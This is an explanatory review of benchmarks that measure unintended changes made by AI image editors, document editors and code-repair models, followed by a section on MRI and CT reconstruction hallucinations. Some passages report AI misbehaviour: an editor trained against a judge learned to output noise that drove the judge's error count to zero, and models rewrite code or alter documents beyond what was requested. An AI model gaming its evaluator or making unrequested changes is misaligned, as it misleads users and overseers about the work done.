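Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, avoid both hand-drawn masks and judges by choosing tasks with exactly one correct output, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right. A program draws coloured shapes on a plain or striped background, writes the instruction and computes the answer. The pixels that differ between the source and the answer form the edit region, and all the others should stay the same. A pixel counts as correct if its colour is within a tolerance t of the answer. The score for one problem is

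IoU@t = CE / (CE + IE + IP)

where CE is the number of correct pixels in the edit region, IE is the number of incorrect ones there, and IP is the number of incorrect pixels everywhere else. Correctly preserved pixels do not appear in the formula, so a large untouched background cannot inflate the score. An editor that returned the source would have almost no correct pixels in the edit region and would score about 0. The final figure, mIoU, averages over 11 tolerances, from an exact match to a difference that is visible at a glance, and over 1,920 problems.

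Nano Banana 2 scored highest of the 11 editors, at 17.1 percent, followed by GPT Image 2 at 16.3 percent. The best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, scored 6.7 percent. Removing a shape was the easiest task, and GPT Image 2 scored 50.6 percent on it. No editor scored above 17.5 percent on any task that involved moving, rotating, reflecting, resizing or slanting a shape. These scores date from June 2026, and newer editors may do better.

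A picture can score 17 percent even when far less than 83 percent of it is wrong. Suppose an editor perfectly recolours a 30 by 30 pixel square in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture, but gets 1 percent of the other pixels wrong. The score is only 8 percent, because about 10,500 incorrect pixels outnumber the 900 correctly edited ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too strict for small or thin edit regions.

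Their separate count of changed pixels is easier to interpret. It uses a moderate colour tolerance, so it omits the faintest shifts. The editors typically changed one to eight times as many pixels as necessary on the largest edits, and 50 to 1,400 times as many on the smallest, which covered fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. At 1,400 times, a 700-pixel edit would change nearly the whole picture. Regenerating the whole image therefore does the most damage relative to the request when the edit is small.

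Unusual colours caused further losses, most of which the headline score does not reflect. Nano Banana 2 exactly reproduced 13.6 percent of the pixels outside the edit region when the colours were standard, but only 0.9 percent when they were nonstandard. Xu and colleagues suggest that standard colours are much more common in the training data, which fits the general tendency of generators to produce typical images.

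Simple shapes are an artificial test, but the results seem to extend at least to charts. On 600 edits to bar charts, scatter plots and similar graphics, the best score was 15.9 percent, and the editors' scores on the two tests were closely related (R² = 0.91). The benchmark leaves out systems that edit by writing code or calling a conventional image program. These would probably do far better on these tasks, because the program could copy every pixel that should stay.

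### Models as judges

A pixel measure can show that something changed on a guitar's headstock but not that the guitar now has another maker's logo. Most recent benchmarks therefore use vision-language models as judges. A judge can give each output a score, choose the better of two outputs, or list the unintended changes it finds.

Asking a model to choose between two outputs seems more reliable than asking it to score each one separately. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods with four models, and the models' choices matched people's judgments more often than their scores did on every aspect tested. They also trained an open model, PVC-Judge, to judge only visual consistency. On 3,506 pairs of outputs that experts had compared, it agreed with the experts 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for GPT-5.1.

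The test favours PVC-Judge somewhat. Seven of the eight editors that produced the test images had also produced its training images, so its advantage might shrink on unfamiliar editors. Most of its training on local edits also used labels from SSIM, LPIPS and similar measures, so it may miss some of the same changes they miss. Users also cannot learn from a comparison whether a particular picture is safe to publish, since the better of two outputs may still have a wrong number in it.

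Lists are more useful for that purpose. Chen and colleagues built a judge that first lists every unintended change it finds in each of 16 outputs for the same request. A language model merges the lists into one checklist without duplicates, and the judge then rechecks every output and marks which items apply. Two annotators checked 565 items from 60 such groups. Both confirmed that 553 items described something visible and that the judge had missed no obvious failure in 58 groups. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the judge attached an item to the wrong output, which affects the count for each output.

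Counting unintended changes is harder than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues ran a small test on 20 computer-drawn scenes, each with up to three conspicuous unintended changes. The largest models they tried got the exact number right 70 percent of the time, and the smallest 40 percent. Even the largest reported some changes where there were none.

When objects are small, model judges often miss changes that people see. In one example from Hong and colleagues, an editor asked to make a blue dustpan red did so, but also turned it into something like a snow shovel and recoloured its black handle. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 both rated the edit flawless. In another output, human annotators found at least two unintended changes outside the target, while Gemini 3 Pro found one and GPT-4.1 found none.

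A related weakness appears when a model inspects a picture without the source. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests whether models notice when an object is missing an essential part. One open model of modest size reported the missing part in only 29 percent of the edited pictures. Telling it to be a careful visual inspector and to work step by step raised this to 46 percent. The model's internal signals separated edited from original pictures much better than its answers did. That gap may partly reflect traces of the editing process, because a generative editor had redrawn 64 percent of the edited pictures.

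Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed better with people's when Hong and colleagues let it zoom in and call a program that finds the regions where the two pictures differ and shows enlarged crops of them side by side. Agreement was highest when the judge also had a hand-drawn box around the target object. For the altered logo, combining the program with the judge is more promising than using either alone, because the program finds the small patch and the judge only has to recognise what is in it.

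People also need clear rules if their judgments are to serve as the standard. The workers in Yosef and colleagues' study reached only fair agreement on whether edits contained something unexpected. Hong and colleagues' four annotators first discussed 100 practice cases and used definitions based on specific failures, such as exactly one altered object outside the target. Their agreement on visual consistency was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The studies used different pictures, which explains some of the gap, but the stricter definitions probably explain much of it.

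### Training editors to change less

Chen and colleagues used the counts from their judge to train an editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, with a method they call ARRO. The editor produced 16 outputs for each of about 10,000 instructions. For each output, the judge counted the requested changes that were missing and the unintended changes. Training then made the editor more likely to produce outputs with fewer of both, with more weight on the unintended changes.

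They also trained the editor with each count alone. When training penalised only missing changes, the editor damaged the rest of the picture. When it penalised only unintended changes, the editor learned to produce meaningless noise, and the judge's count of unintended changes fell to about zero. Noise preserves nothing of the original picture, so the judge failed as well as the editor. This shows how far training can exploit a judge that looks accurate on ordinary edits.

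With both counts, the editor's average EditScore over four benchmarks rose from 5.21 to 5.88 out of 10. EditScore is a separate judge that grades instruction-following, consistency and image quality. Nearly all of the improvement came from instruction-following, which rose from 6.60 to 7.35. Consistency, which concerns unintended changes, fell slightly from 8.36 to 8.31. EditScore is not fully independent of the training, because it and the training judge are both from the Qwen3-VL model family.

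The pixel measure is more independent, and it did improve. On 600 edits, the average difference outside a mask of the target object fell by 8.4 percent. Much of this may be a general benefit of training on feedback, since an editor that Chen and colleagues trained with EditScore's own grades reduced the difference by 6.8 percent. The list-based counts added little by this measure, although the editor trained with EditScore's grades followed instructions much less well.

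Preservation may have improved even though the consistency score stayed flat. EditScore's consistency grade varied between 8.3 and 9.2 even in a test where every change was intended, so it is probably too imprecise to detect an 8 percent reduction. But the pixel measure is an average, so it would improve if the sky were preserved slightly better, even if small lettering came out as badly as before.

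Human comparisons do not settle whether the new method better preserves what an edit should leave unchanged. Ten students compared pairs of outputs for 60 edits. They preferred the new method to the EditScore-trained editor in 61 percent of judgments, preferred the EditScore-trained editor in 23 percent, and called the rest ties. The method also improved a second editor, OmniGen2, which won 54 percent of comparisons with its original version and lost 29 percent. In both cases the students judged overall quality, so better instruction-following could explain their preferences. They did not compare the trained FLUX editor with the original. A study of preservation would need to include that comparison and ask the students specifically what had changed outside the request.

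## Measuring damage to documents, and over repeated edits

Finding every change is much easier in plain text than in images, because a diff program can compare two versions of a file and list every line or character that differs. Deciding which of those differences matter is harder.

### Comparing two versions of a text

Suppose a user asks a language model to shorten the instructions in a recipe that calls for 200 g of butter. Without being asked, the model might change the amount to 800 g, which would ruin the dish, or to 0.2 kg, which is the same amount in another unit.

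A line diff flags the butter line in both outputs, and a character diff scores the harmless change as larger than the harmful one. The usual character measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "200 g" to "800 g" takes one edit, while changing it to "0.2 kg", which is the same amount, takes four.

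A parsed comparison converts each text into structured data and compares the data. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built parsers for 52 kinds of document. Their recipe parser extracts the name, quantity and unit of each ingredient, along with the steps and tips. The comparison uses amounts instead of characters, so 200 g matches 0.2 kg but not 800 g. Reordering the ingredient list does not affect the result.

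The final score is a weighted sum, with 40 percent for ingredients, 40 percent for steps and 20 percent for tips. If a recipe has ten equally weighted ingredients, getting one completely wrong lowers the score by at most 4 points out of 100, whereas dropping the tips lowers it by 20. Laban and colleagues' claim that an error like 800 g of butter "can severely impact the overall score" therefore seems optimistic. Like image scores that average over pixels, a parsed score can stay high despite one serious error.

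A parser also misses whatever its designer left out, which is a particular problem for word-processor files, where formatting is part of the content. *WordInferBench* (2026) has coding agents edit Microsoft Word documents, then uses Word's own programming interface to read the contents and formatting of the objects in the file. It scores the requested change separately from the preservation of everything else. An output passes the preservation check only if the program finds no differences outside the target in the objects it covers, so a single wrong figure there fails the whole check instead of slightly lowering an average.

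Strict checks cause false alarms, though. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which presents a benchmark for editing office files, describes a check that rejected the exact approved value because the reference answer contained a rounded one. Another check rejected an exclusion because it lacked the expected phrase.

The third option is to ask a language model whether the two texts mean the same thing. This needs no parser, and a good model can match 0.2 kg with 200 g. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate the similarity of nearly 10,000 pairs of documents and compared its ratings with their parsed scores. The rank correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the two documents were within 20 percent of each other in length, because large differences in length make damage easy to detect by any method. For Levenshtein distance, the correlation on the similar-length pairs was about 0.40.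 GPT 5.4 tended to rate documents too highly when they looked right but contained serious errors, while the character measures penalised harmless rewording.

This comparison takes the parsed scores as correct, so it shows that the methods disagree but not which one is right. Laban and colleagues tested their parsers by deleting parts of each document and confirming that the score fell at least in proportion. That test is a good check for missing content but a weaker one for altered content, such as the butter.

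A diff is still the natural place to start when checking a small edit. If the tool changed only what it was asked to, the diff is short, and a person or a model judge can check every change. A diff is much less useful once the tool has reordered or reworded most of the document.

### Over-editing in code and in prose

Programmers can run tests to see whether a repair works, but a repair that passes may still have rewritten far more than it needed to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this by planting one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest repair exactly, and in half of the functions it was a change to a single token. Their main measure is

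excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the buggy function, G is the known repair and M is the model's output. The distance d is Levenshtein distance counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer version. If a 100-token function needs one token changed and the model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. That is close to the average for the leading models they tested, which was 0.195 among repairs that passed the tests.

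In one example, a function needed a one-line correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and code to handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

A large patch can be reasonable, since a bug may have several sensible fixes. In a blind audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, 82 percent of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternatives. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs and judged which was more faithful to the original code. Where they reached a decision, the measure matched their choice 97 percent of the time.

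When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of functions that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the extra editing was not making the code more correct. Two thirds of the excess remained, however, and neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably reduced it.

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) instead measured edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, repaired 86 percent of the programs, but its edit precision was only 62 percent. They also asked models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol left 48 percent of them untouched, and 9 percent of its outputs failed the tests. The request implied that something was wrong, which excuses some of the editing, but not the edits that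 broke working programs.

Both Zhan and colleagues and *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) blame a common training method, which rewards a model whenever its program passes the tests, however much the model has changed. In the *QiMeng-PRepair* experiments, repairs became more accurate as this training went on, but the edits became larger. Zhan and colleagues' results are more mixed than their summary suggests. On programs not used in training, the method lowered edit precision in all three models they trained, for example from 36 to 30 percent in the smallest. Yet the average number of edited lines fell in two of the three, from 15.3 to 13.8 and from 13.7 to 11.9.

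Zhan and colleagues added a reward for making the necessary edits and no others, which cut the average edit to about three lines while the pass rate stayed about the same. The models trained this way left roughly half of the bug-free programs unchanged, up from about a third, but that is still a poor result because none of those programs needed changes.

Researchers who work on grammar correction have dealt with the same problem for longer. They distinguish fluency editing, which may improve the style, from minimal editing, which should correct only clear errors. Language models are good at the first and tend to slip into it when asked for the second. The standard score for minimal editing compares a tool's edits with those of human annotators:

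F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of the tool's edits that are right, and R is recall, the share of errors it corrects. A tool with precision of 0.8 and recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, but swapping the two figures lowers the score to 0.44. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the field regards a wrong change as worse than a missed error. Most people who ask for a small edit to a finished document would probably agree.

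Some remedies need no retraining. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) combines several corrections of the same text and keeps only the edits that enough of them share. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) puts a batch of text in the prompt for the model to correct at once. Voting should remove unneeded edits that the model makes only occasionally, but a rewording that it makes every time would remain.

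### DELEGATE-52

These tests mostly involve one edit to a short text. But people who delegate work to a model may have it edit the same document many times, with each edit starting from the previous output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), an early study of this, repeatedly translated texts and found that the information became distorted.

DELEGATE-52, which Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research released in April 2026, is a much broader test. It covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and crystallography to subtitles and weaving patterns, with 310 work environments in total and six in nearly every domain. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several possible editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related documents that the tasks don't require.

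The benchmark pairs every edit with its inverse, because checking thousands of complicated edits by hand would be very expensive. In one environment, the model first splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would return the exact source after this round trip, so nobody needs to write a correct answer for the intermediate step. Where an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of some sections, the model is instructed to record that information in a separate file.

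The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is the parsed comparison for that domain. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Every interaction was a fresh session, so a model saw only the current version and could not look back at the original.

The next table gives the scores of the three best models and one older model. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the document's score by 10 points or more.

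| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

On a weighted similarity score, the three best models lost an average of 25 percent, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A 25 percent loss on this score does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

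The averages also don't show how the damage happens. Sudden large losses account for 81 to 86 percent of the total decline in the three best models, and for even more in most of the weaker ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these losses averaged 19.2 points per run across all runs. Only 38 percent of its runs had one, so the affected documents lost an average of about 50 points (19.2 / 0.38). Its smaller losses totaled only about 3 points per run. These figures count every drop, although documents sometimes regained a few points later. A typical document was therefore nearly intact after Gemini's 20 interactions, but a large minority were badly damaged. A few spot checks could easily miss those documents, which would be less likely if every document slowly lost a fifth of its content.

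Results varied widely by domain. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met that standard in Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from deleted content and how much from altered content. In 38 domains, they counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after editing. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and a score of 0.70, the missing ingredient accounts for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss and altered content for the other 0.20.

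By this method, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The method probably undercounts deletion, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the count unchanged. In a second analysis, which labelled individual failures, deletion's share varied less across models, from 28 to 43 percent. Both analyses suggest that the better models mostly leave wrong content in the document, which is harder to spot than deletion because the length stays about the same.

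### Longer documents, more edits and tools

Laban and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 in five domains. After 20 interactions, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 percent, and documents of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9 percent. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and by 3.6 points after ten. A constant loss per round trip would have reached 7 points. Long documents clearly scored lower, but the penalty for length grew more slowly than the number of edits, so the figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that document size and the number of edits "compound multiplicatively".

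The overall decline slowed too. If every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have ended at about 72 percent instead of 80.9. The slowdown is probably partly because most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the tasks start to repeat. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1 percent when it repeated a single task ten times, compared with 66.9 percent when it rotated through different ones. But the decline did not stop, and after 100 interactions GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7 percent.

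Removing the distractors raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 percent, and the scores of the three other models in that experiment by 3 to 8 points. Users can often take this precaution easily by giving a model only the file that needs editing.

Giving models tools made the results worse. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent, and four models lost 6 points on average, even though they could use the tools to skip the distractors. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, only let a model read, overwrite or delete a file, run a Python script, or declare the task finished. It had no command for replacing one passage, so a model had to write a script to make a patch. In about half of its tasks, GPT 5.4 used only the file-writing tool, which meant retyping the file. Access to tools therefore doesn't prevent damage by itself, but the experiment provides little evidence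 about editors built around patches.

### What this means for a small edit

DELEGATE-52's rules require substantial transformations, such as splitting, sorting, converting or reclassifying a document's contents. Correcting one date would not qualify, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the benchmark that asking a model to make that correction puts a quarter of the document at risk.

The data provide only weak evidence about simpler edits. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that involved one kind of operation averaged 94.0 percent, while those that combined five averaged 82.6 percent. Tasks that involved splitting and merging scored lower than others, and tasks that involved manipulating short strings scored higher. But these last two correlations were only −0.08 and +0.07, so each kind of operation explains less than 1 percent of the variation in scores.

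In the main experiment, models also had to output every modified file in full. Some of the damage may therefore come from retyping and some from the difficulty of the tasks, and the study does not separate the two. A better test for small edits would change one value in each of the same documents, once by having the model retype the file and once by having a program apply a patch. The patch should cause far less damage. Some of the risk that DELEGATE-52 measures still applies to small corrections if a chatbot retypes the document for each one.

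A round trip also cannot show which step failed. If the model puts a travel expense in the file for office supplies, merging the files still restores the ledger, so the mistake doesn't affect the score. If the model splits the ledger perfectly but merges the files in the wrong order, the reconstruction score falls because the model failed to follow the instruction, and the score doesn't separate that failure from unintended changes.

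A model could also score well by barely attempting the edit. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check 12,409 steps for this and found that models had attempted at least part of the task in 94 percent of them, and only part in 17 percent. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification published in May 2026 after the paper drew wide attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps, "not a measure of overall model capability, task success, or user outcomes". It reports losses of roughly 19 to 34 percent for strong models over 20 interactions, and under 1 percent for Python. It also says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible,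 particularly for tools that apply patches, but Microsoft gives no measurements to support this claim.

The scores in the table date from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. OpenAI's scores on the benchmark rose from 14.7 percent with GPT 4o to 71.5 percent with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, which suggests that the newer models would do better.

More recent tests of Word editing use different tasks but still find problems. *WordEval* (2026) tested whether eight agent systems made edits correctly and preserved the rest of the document. Many struggled even with single edits, and the strongest system scored lower when a task combined several.

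### Repeated edits to images

Laban and colleagues ran a small version of their experiment on six photographs with nine image models. No model scored above 64 percent after a single round trip. After 20 interactions, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image, scored about 30 percent. The researchers conclude that image models degrade their material "far more severely" than text models do.

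The experiment does not support such a strong comparison. Many of the image edits have no exact inverse. For example, one edit turns foliage to autumn colours, and the reverse instruction is to make it a more spring-like green, with no shade specified. Others repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh or replace chicken with salmon, and a model in a fresh session has no record of what the original looked like. Even a perfect editor would lose points on such tasks, so the low scores are partly a result of the design. The image score also combines structural similarity, colour distribution and pixel error, so 30 percent on it is not comparable with 30 percent on a parsed recipe.

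A later benchmark, *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids inverse edits. It gave image editors 100 pictures and eight successive instructions for each. After every turn, a vision-language model compared the result with the original picture, taking into account all the instructions so far, and scored content consistency from 0 to 10.

| Editor | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
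| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.58 | 8.53 | 6.80 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.54 | 8.82 | 6.42 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.43 | 7.51 | 5.56 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 8.77 | 5.08 | 1.76 |

The scoring rules exaggerate the decline, so the ranking of the editors is more informative than the size of the drop. If an editor scores below 6 for either consistency or following the instruction, the sequence counts as failed, and both scores are set to zero for every later turn. An average of 7.5 at turn 8 could mean that all 100 pictures had drifted moderately, or that 80 were still at 9.4 and 20 had failed earlier, perhaps because the editor missed an instruction rather than because it damaged the picture.

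The team that built the benchmark also trained Qwen-Image-MTEdit. Its training sequences came from an image generator that drew four stages of an edit side by side on one large canvas, so no stage was made by re-editing an earlier output. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on such canvases scored 4.44 for consistency at turn 8, compared with 3.84 for a model trained on ordinary step-by-step sequences.

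Chen, Wang and colleagues also scored the visual quality of each picture without comparing it with the original, and this score never drops to zero after a failure. Over the eight turns, it fell only from 4.17 to 4.05 out of 5 for Nano Banana Pro and from 4.22 to 4.17 for GPT Image 2. The eighth picture can look as clean as the first even when its content has drifted. Comparing each version only with the one before may not reveal the drift, because each change can be too small to notice. It is safer to keep the original and compare every new version with it.

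## Why MRI and CT reconstruction can invent or erase detail

An MRI or CT scanner records signals from the body, and software then computes an image consistent with them, a step called reconstruction. If the software adds or removes a detail and the image still looks plausible, the error is called a hallucination. Radiologists usually have only the reconstructed image, and they can't compare it with an original as the user of an image editor can, because no original image exists.

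### How a scanner produces an image

An MRI scanner uses magnetic fields and radio waves to make protons in the body release signals, as NIST's *How Does an MRI Machine Work?* explains. To locate the signals, the scanner varies its magnetic field from place to place, which shifts their frequency and phase. Each reading therefore combines signals from a whole slice of the body and describes one pattern of stripes in the image, such as wide horizontal bands or fine diagonal lines. The readings fill a grid called k-space, with broad shapes near the centre and fine detail towards the edge. Once the grid is full, a standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, adds up the stripes to make the image.

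The scanner usually fills the grid line by line while the patient lies still, which takes time. An accelerated scan skips some lines. At eightfold acceleration, it collects about an eighth of the lines.

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions. Each reading gives the total absorption along one line, and the software works out how much each point on the line absorbed. X-rays carry some risk, so hospitals try to use as little radiation as they can. A weaker beam makes every reading noisier, and fewer directions leave gaps between the lines.

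Conventional calculations turn these gaps into streaks, blur or ghostly copies of the anatomy. A learned model can produce a much cleaner picture. Developers typically start with complete scans, delete some of the measurements, and train the model to recover the complete image from the rest. The model learns what knees or brains usually look like and fills the gaps accordingly. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes this knowledge as "not specific to the person being scanned". That knowledge is often good enough, since one healthy knee is much like another. It is least reliable for a small or rare abnormality, which may be the reason for the scan.

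### Two pixels and one measurement

Researchers usually write the problem as

y = f(x) + e

where x is the true image, y is the list of measurements and e is noise. The function f is the forward model, the mathematical description of how a scanner turns a body into measurements. For CT, it adds up the absorption along each line. For accelerated MRI, it computes the stripe patterns and leaves out the skipped ones. Reconstruction goes the other way, from y to an estimate of x.

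Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 10, and the scanner measures only their sum, without noise. The reading is 10. The true image could be (5, 5), (10, 0), (0, 10) or anything in between, and no calculation can determine which. Three terms describe the situation:

- The null space consists of the differences between images that a linear forward model cannot register. (A model is linear if adding two images adds their measurements, which is roughly true of MRI and CT.) Here, the null space contains every change of the form (t, −t), which raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount.
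- Data consistency is agreement between a reconstructed image and the scanner's actual measurements, to within the noise. The image (7, 3) is consistent with a reading of 10, and (7, 4) is not.
- The feasible set contains all realistic images that would explain the same measurements, allowing for noise. Here, it is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between any two images in it, which is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. No method can guarantee a worst-case error smaller than half of that, or 7.1. Whatever image a method returns for a reading of 10, its distances to (10, 0) and (0, 10) must add up to at least 14.1, the straight-line distance between those two images. At least one of the distances is therefore 7.1 or more, and the image at that distance could be the true one. Only returning (5, 5) keeps the worst-case error at 7.1.

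Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*. They define the kernel size as the largest diameter of the feasible set over all possible measurements. In the example, the diameter is 2.8 for a reading of 2 and reaches its maximum of 14.1 for a reading of 10, so the kernel size is 14.1. The smallest achievable worst-case error is always between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. This limit depends on the forward model, the noise and the set of realistic images, so a better reconstruction method cannot lower it.

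The worst-case error can reach the full kernel size if the answer has to look realistic. Suppose that in real bodies exactly one of the two pixels is bright, so that only (10, 0) and (0, 10) are realistic. Returning (5, 5) still limits the error to 7.1, but it shows two grey pixels, which never occur in a real body. A method that must return a realistic image has to pick (10, 0) or (0, 10) and risks an error of 14.1. Sharpening the blurred guitar logo involved the same choice between leaving the image blurred and adding convincing detail that might be wrong.

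A worst case may be very rare, so average error matters too. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit on average error: no method can get it below half the average distance between images that share the same measurements. Developers can estimate this limit before they train a model if they can find or generate enough of those images. The paper's examples are microscopy and satellite images.

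The gaps in real scans are much larger. If an MRI image has 320 by 320 pixels and a simplified scanner with one receiver coil skips seven-eighths of k-space, there are roughly 90,000 independent ways to change the image without changing the readings. Most of these changes would produce something that looks nothing like a body, so requiring the image to be realistic rules out much of the feasible set. In a learned model, the standard for what counts as realistic comes from the training data.

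### Errors that fit the measurements

Software can check data consistency without knowing the true image by applying the forward model to the reconstruction and comparing the result with the readings. Suppose the only reading is the sum of two pixels, and the true image is (0, 10). A reconstruction of (9, 5) fails the check because its sum is 14, but (10, 0) passes because its sum is 10, even though it puts the entire signal in the wrong pixel.

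Haltmeier and Hwang (2026), in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, call false features that contradict the measurements unacceptable, because the measurements are the only information about the patient. They regard false features that fit the measurements as unavoidable to some extent.

Haltmeier and Hwang describe the null-space network, a type of model designed so that its images cannot contradict the measurements. A conventional method first produces an image that fits the measurements, and the network may then make only changes that lie in the null space. In the two-pixel example, it could start from (5, 5) and move to (8, 2), but it could not change the sum. The design depends on the starting image fitting the measurements, but images from filtered back-projection, the standard CT calculation, generally don't fit them when some readings are missing.

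Forcing an image to agree strictly with its measurements can also preserve noise or, when the readings are faulty, create false detail. As Granstedt and colleagues note, a network that cannot alter the measured part of an image cannot remove noise from it. *DM4CT* (2026), a benchmark of CT reconstruction with diffusion models (generators that turn noise into an image step by step), includes a test on industrial scans with only 80 views, noise and ring artifacts (false circles in the image). In that test, ReSample, a method that explicitly optimises data consistency, suppressed the rings but introduced new structured distortions. According to the paper, this was probably because the method spread the inconsistencies behind the rings across the whole image.

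### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers define hallucinations in several ways, and the definitions disagree about some ordinary errors. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, define them by where the error lies. They split each image into a part that the measurements determine reliably and a part in the null space. (They also count as null space anything that the scanner registers too weakly to recover from the noise.) Two maps then show the hallucinations:

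measured map = measured part of the reconstruction − stable estimate from the data alone

null-space map = null-space part of the reconstruction − null-space part of the true image

In the two-pixel example, the true image (0, 10) splits into a measured part (5, 5) and a null-space part (−5, 5). The false reconstruction (10, 0) splits into (5, 5) and (5, −5). The measured map is zero and the null-space map is (10, −10), so the entire error is in the part the scanner did not measure. Computing the null-space map requires the true image, which is available in simulations but not for a patient. The definition also sets the null-space map to zero wherever a method adds nothing to the null space, so (5, 5) contains no hallucination under this definition, even though it is also wrong.

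Bhadra and colleagues tested this on simulated MRI scans with threefold undersampling. They trained a neural network called a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that use no training images. The U-Net hallucinated less than the other two on adult brains, but about as much as they did on images of children with epilepsy, which came from different scanners. Noise in the measurements also caused one false structure to appear in all three methods' results. This did not count as a hallucination because no method's assumptions had caused it.

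Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error, whatever its cause. A hallucination is impactful if it worsens the device's performance at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. How plausible an error must be depends on the user and the task, so the same error could be a hallucination for a patient and an obvious mistake for a doctor. A benign hallucination can also become impactful if someone later uses the image for another purpose.

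Granstedt and colleagues illustrate the definition with CT images. One has visible streaks because the scanner covered only a limited range of angles. In another, an AI model sharpened a low-resolution scan and added two loops of bowel that do not exist. The false loops are obvious only when compared with a reference image made from complete data. They consider both errors impactful but call only the bowel loops a hallucination. The table applies both definitions to these errors and two variations.

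| Error | Hallucination for Bhadra and colleagues? | Hallucination for Granstedt and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks in a conventional image that adds nothing to the null space | No | No, because they are obvious and have a known cause |
| Similar streaks that a learned model produces in the null space | Yes | No, if readers recognise them |
| False bowel loop that a model adds to fill a gap | Yes | Yes |
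| False bowel loop that comes from noise in the readings | No | Yes, if readers would believe it |

Separating measured and null-space parts is better for finding the cause of an error. The FDA researchers' definition is more useful for judging danger to patients, because a radiologist can discount a streak but not a convincing false bowel loop. However, no formula measures plausibility, so someone has to test it on readers. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses a definition between these two, which covers any meaningful-looking false content that the software introduces and separates visible artifacts from details that look reasonable by themselves.

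### When false detail can pass from one image to another

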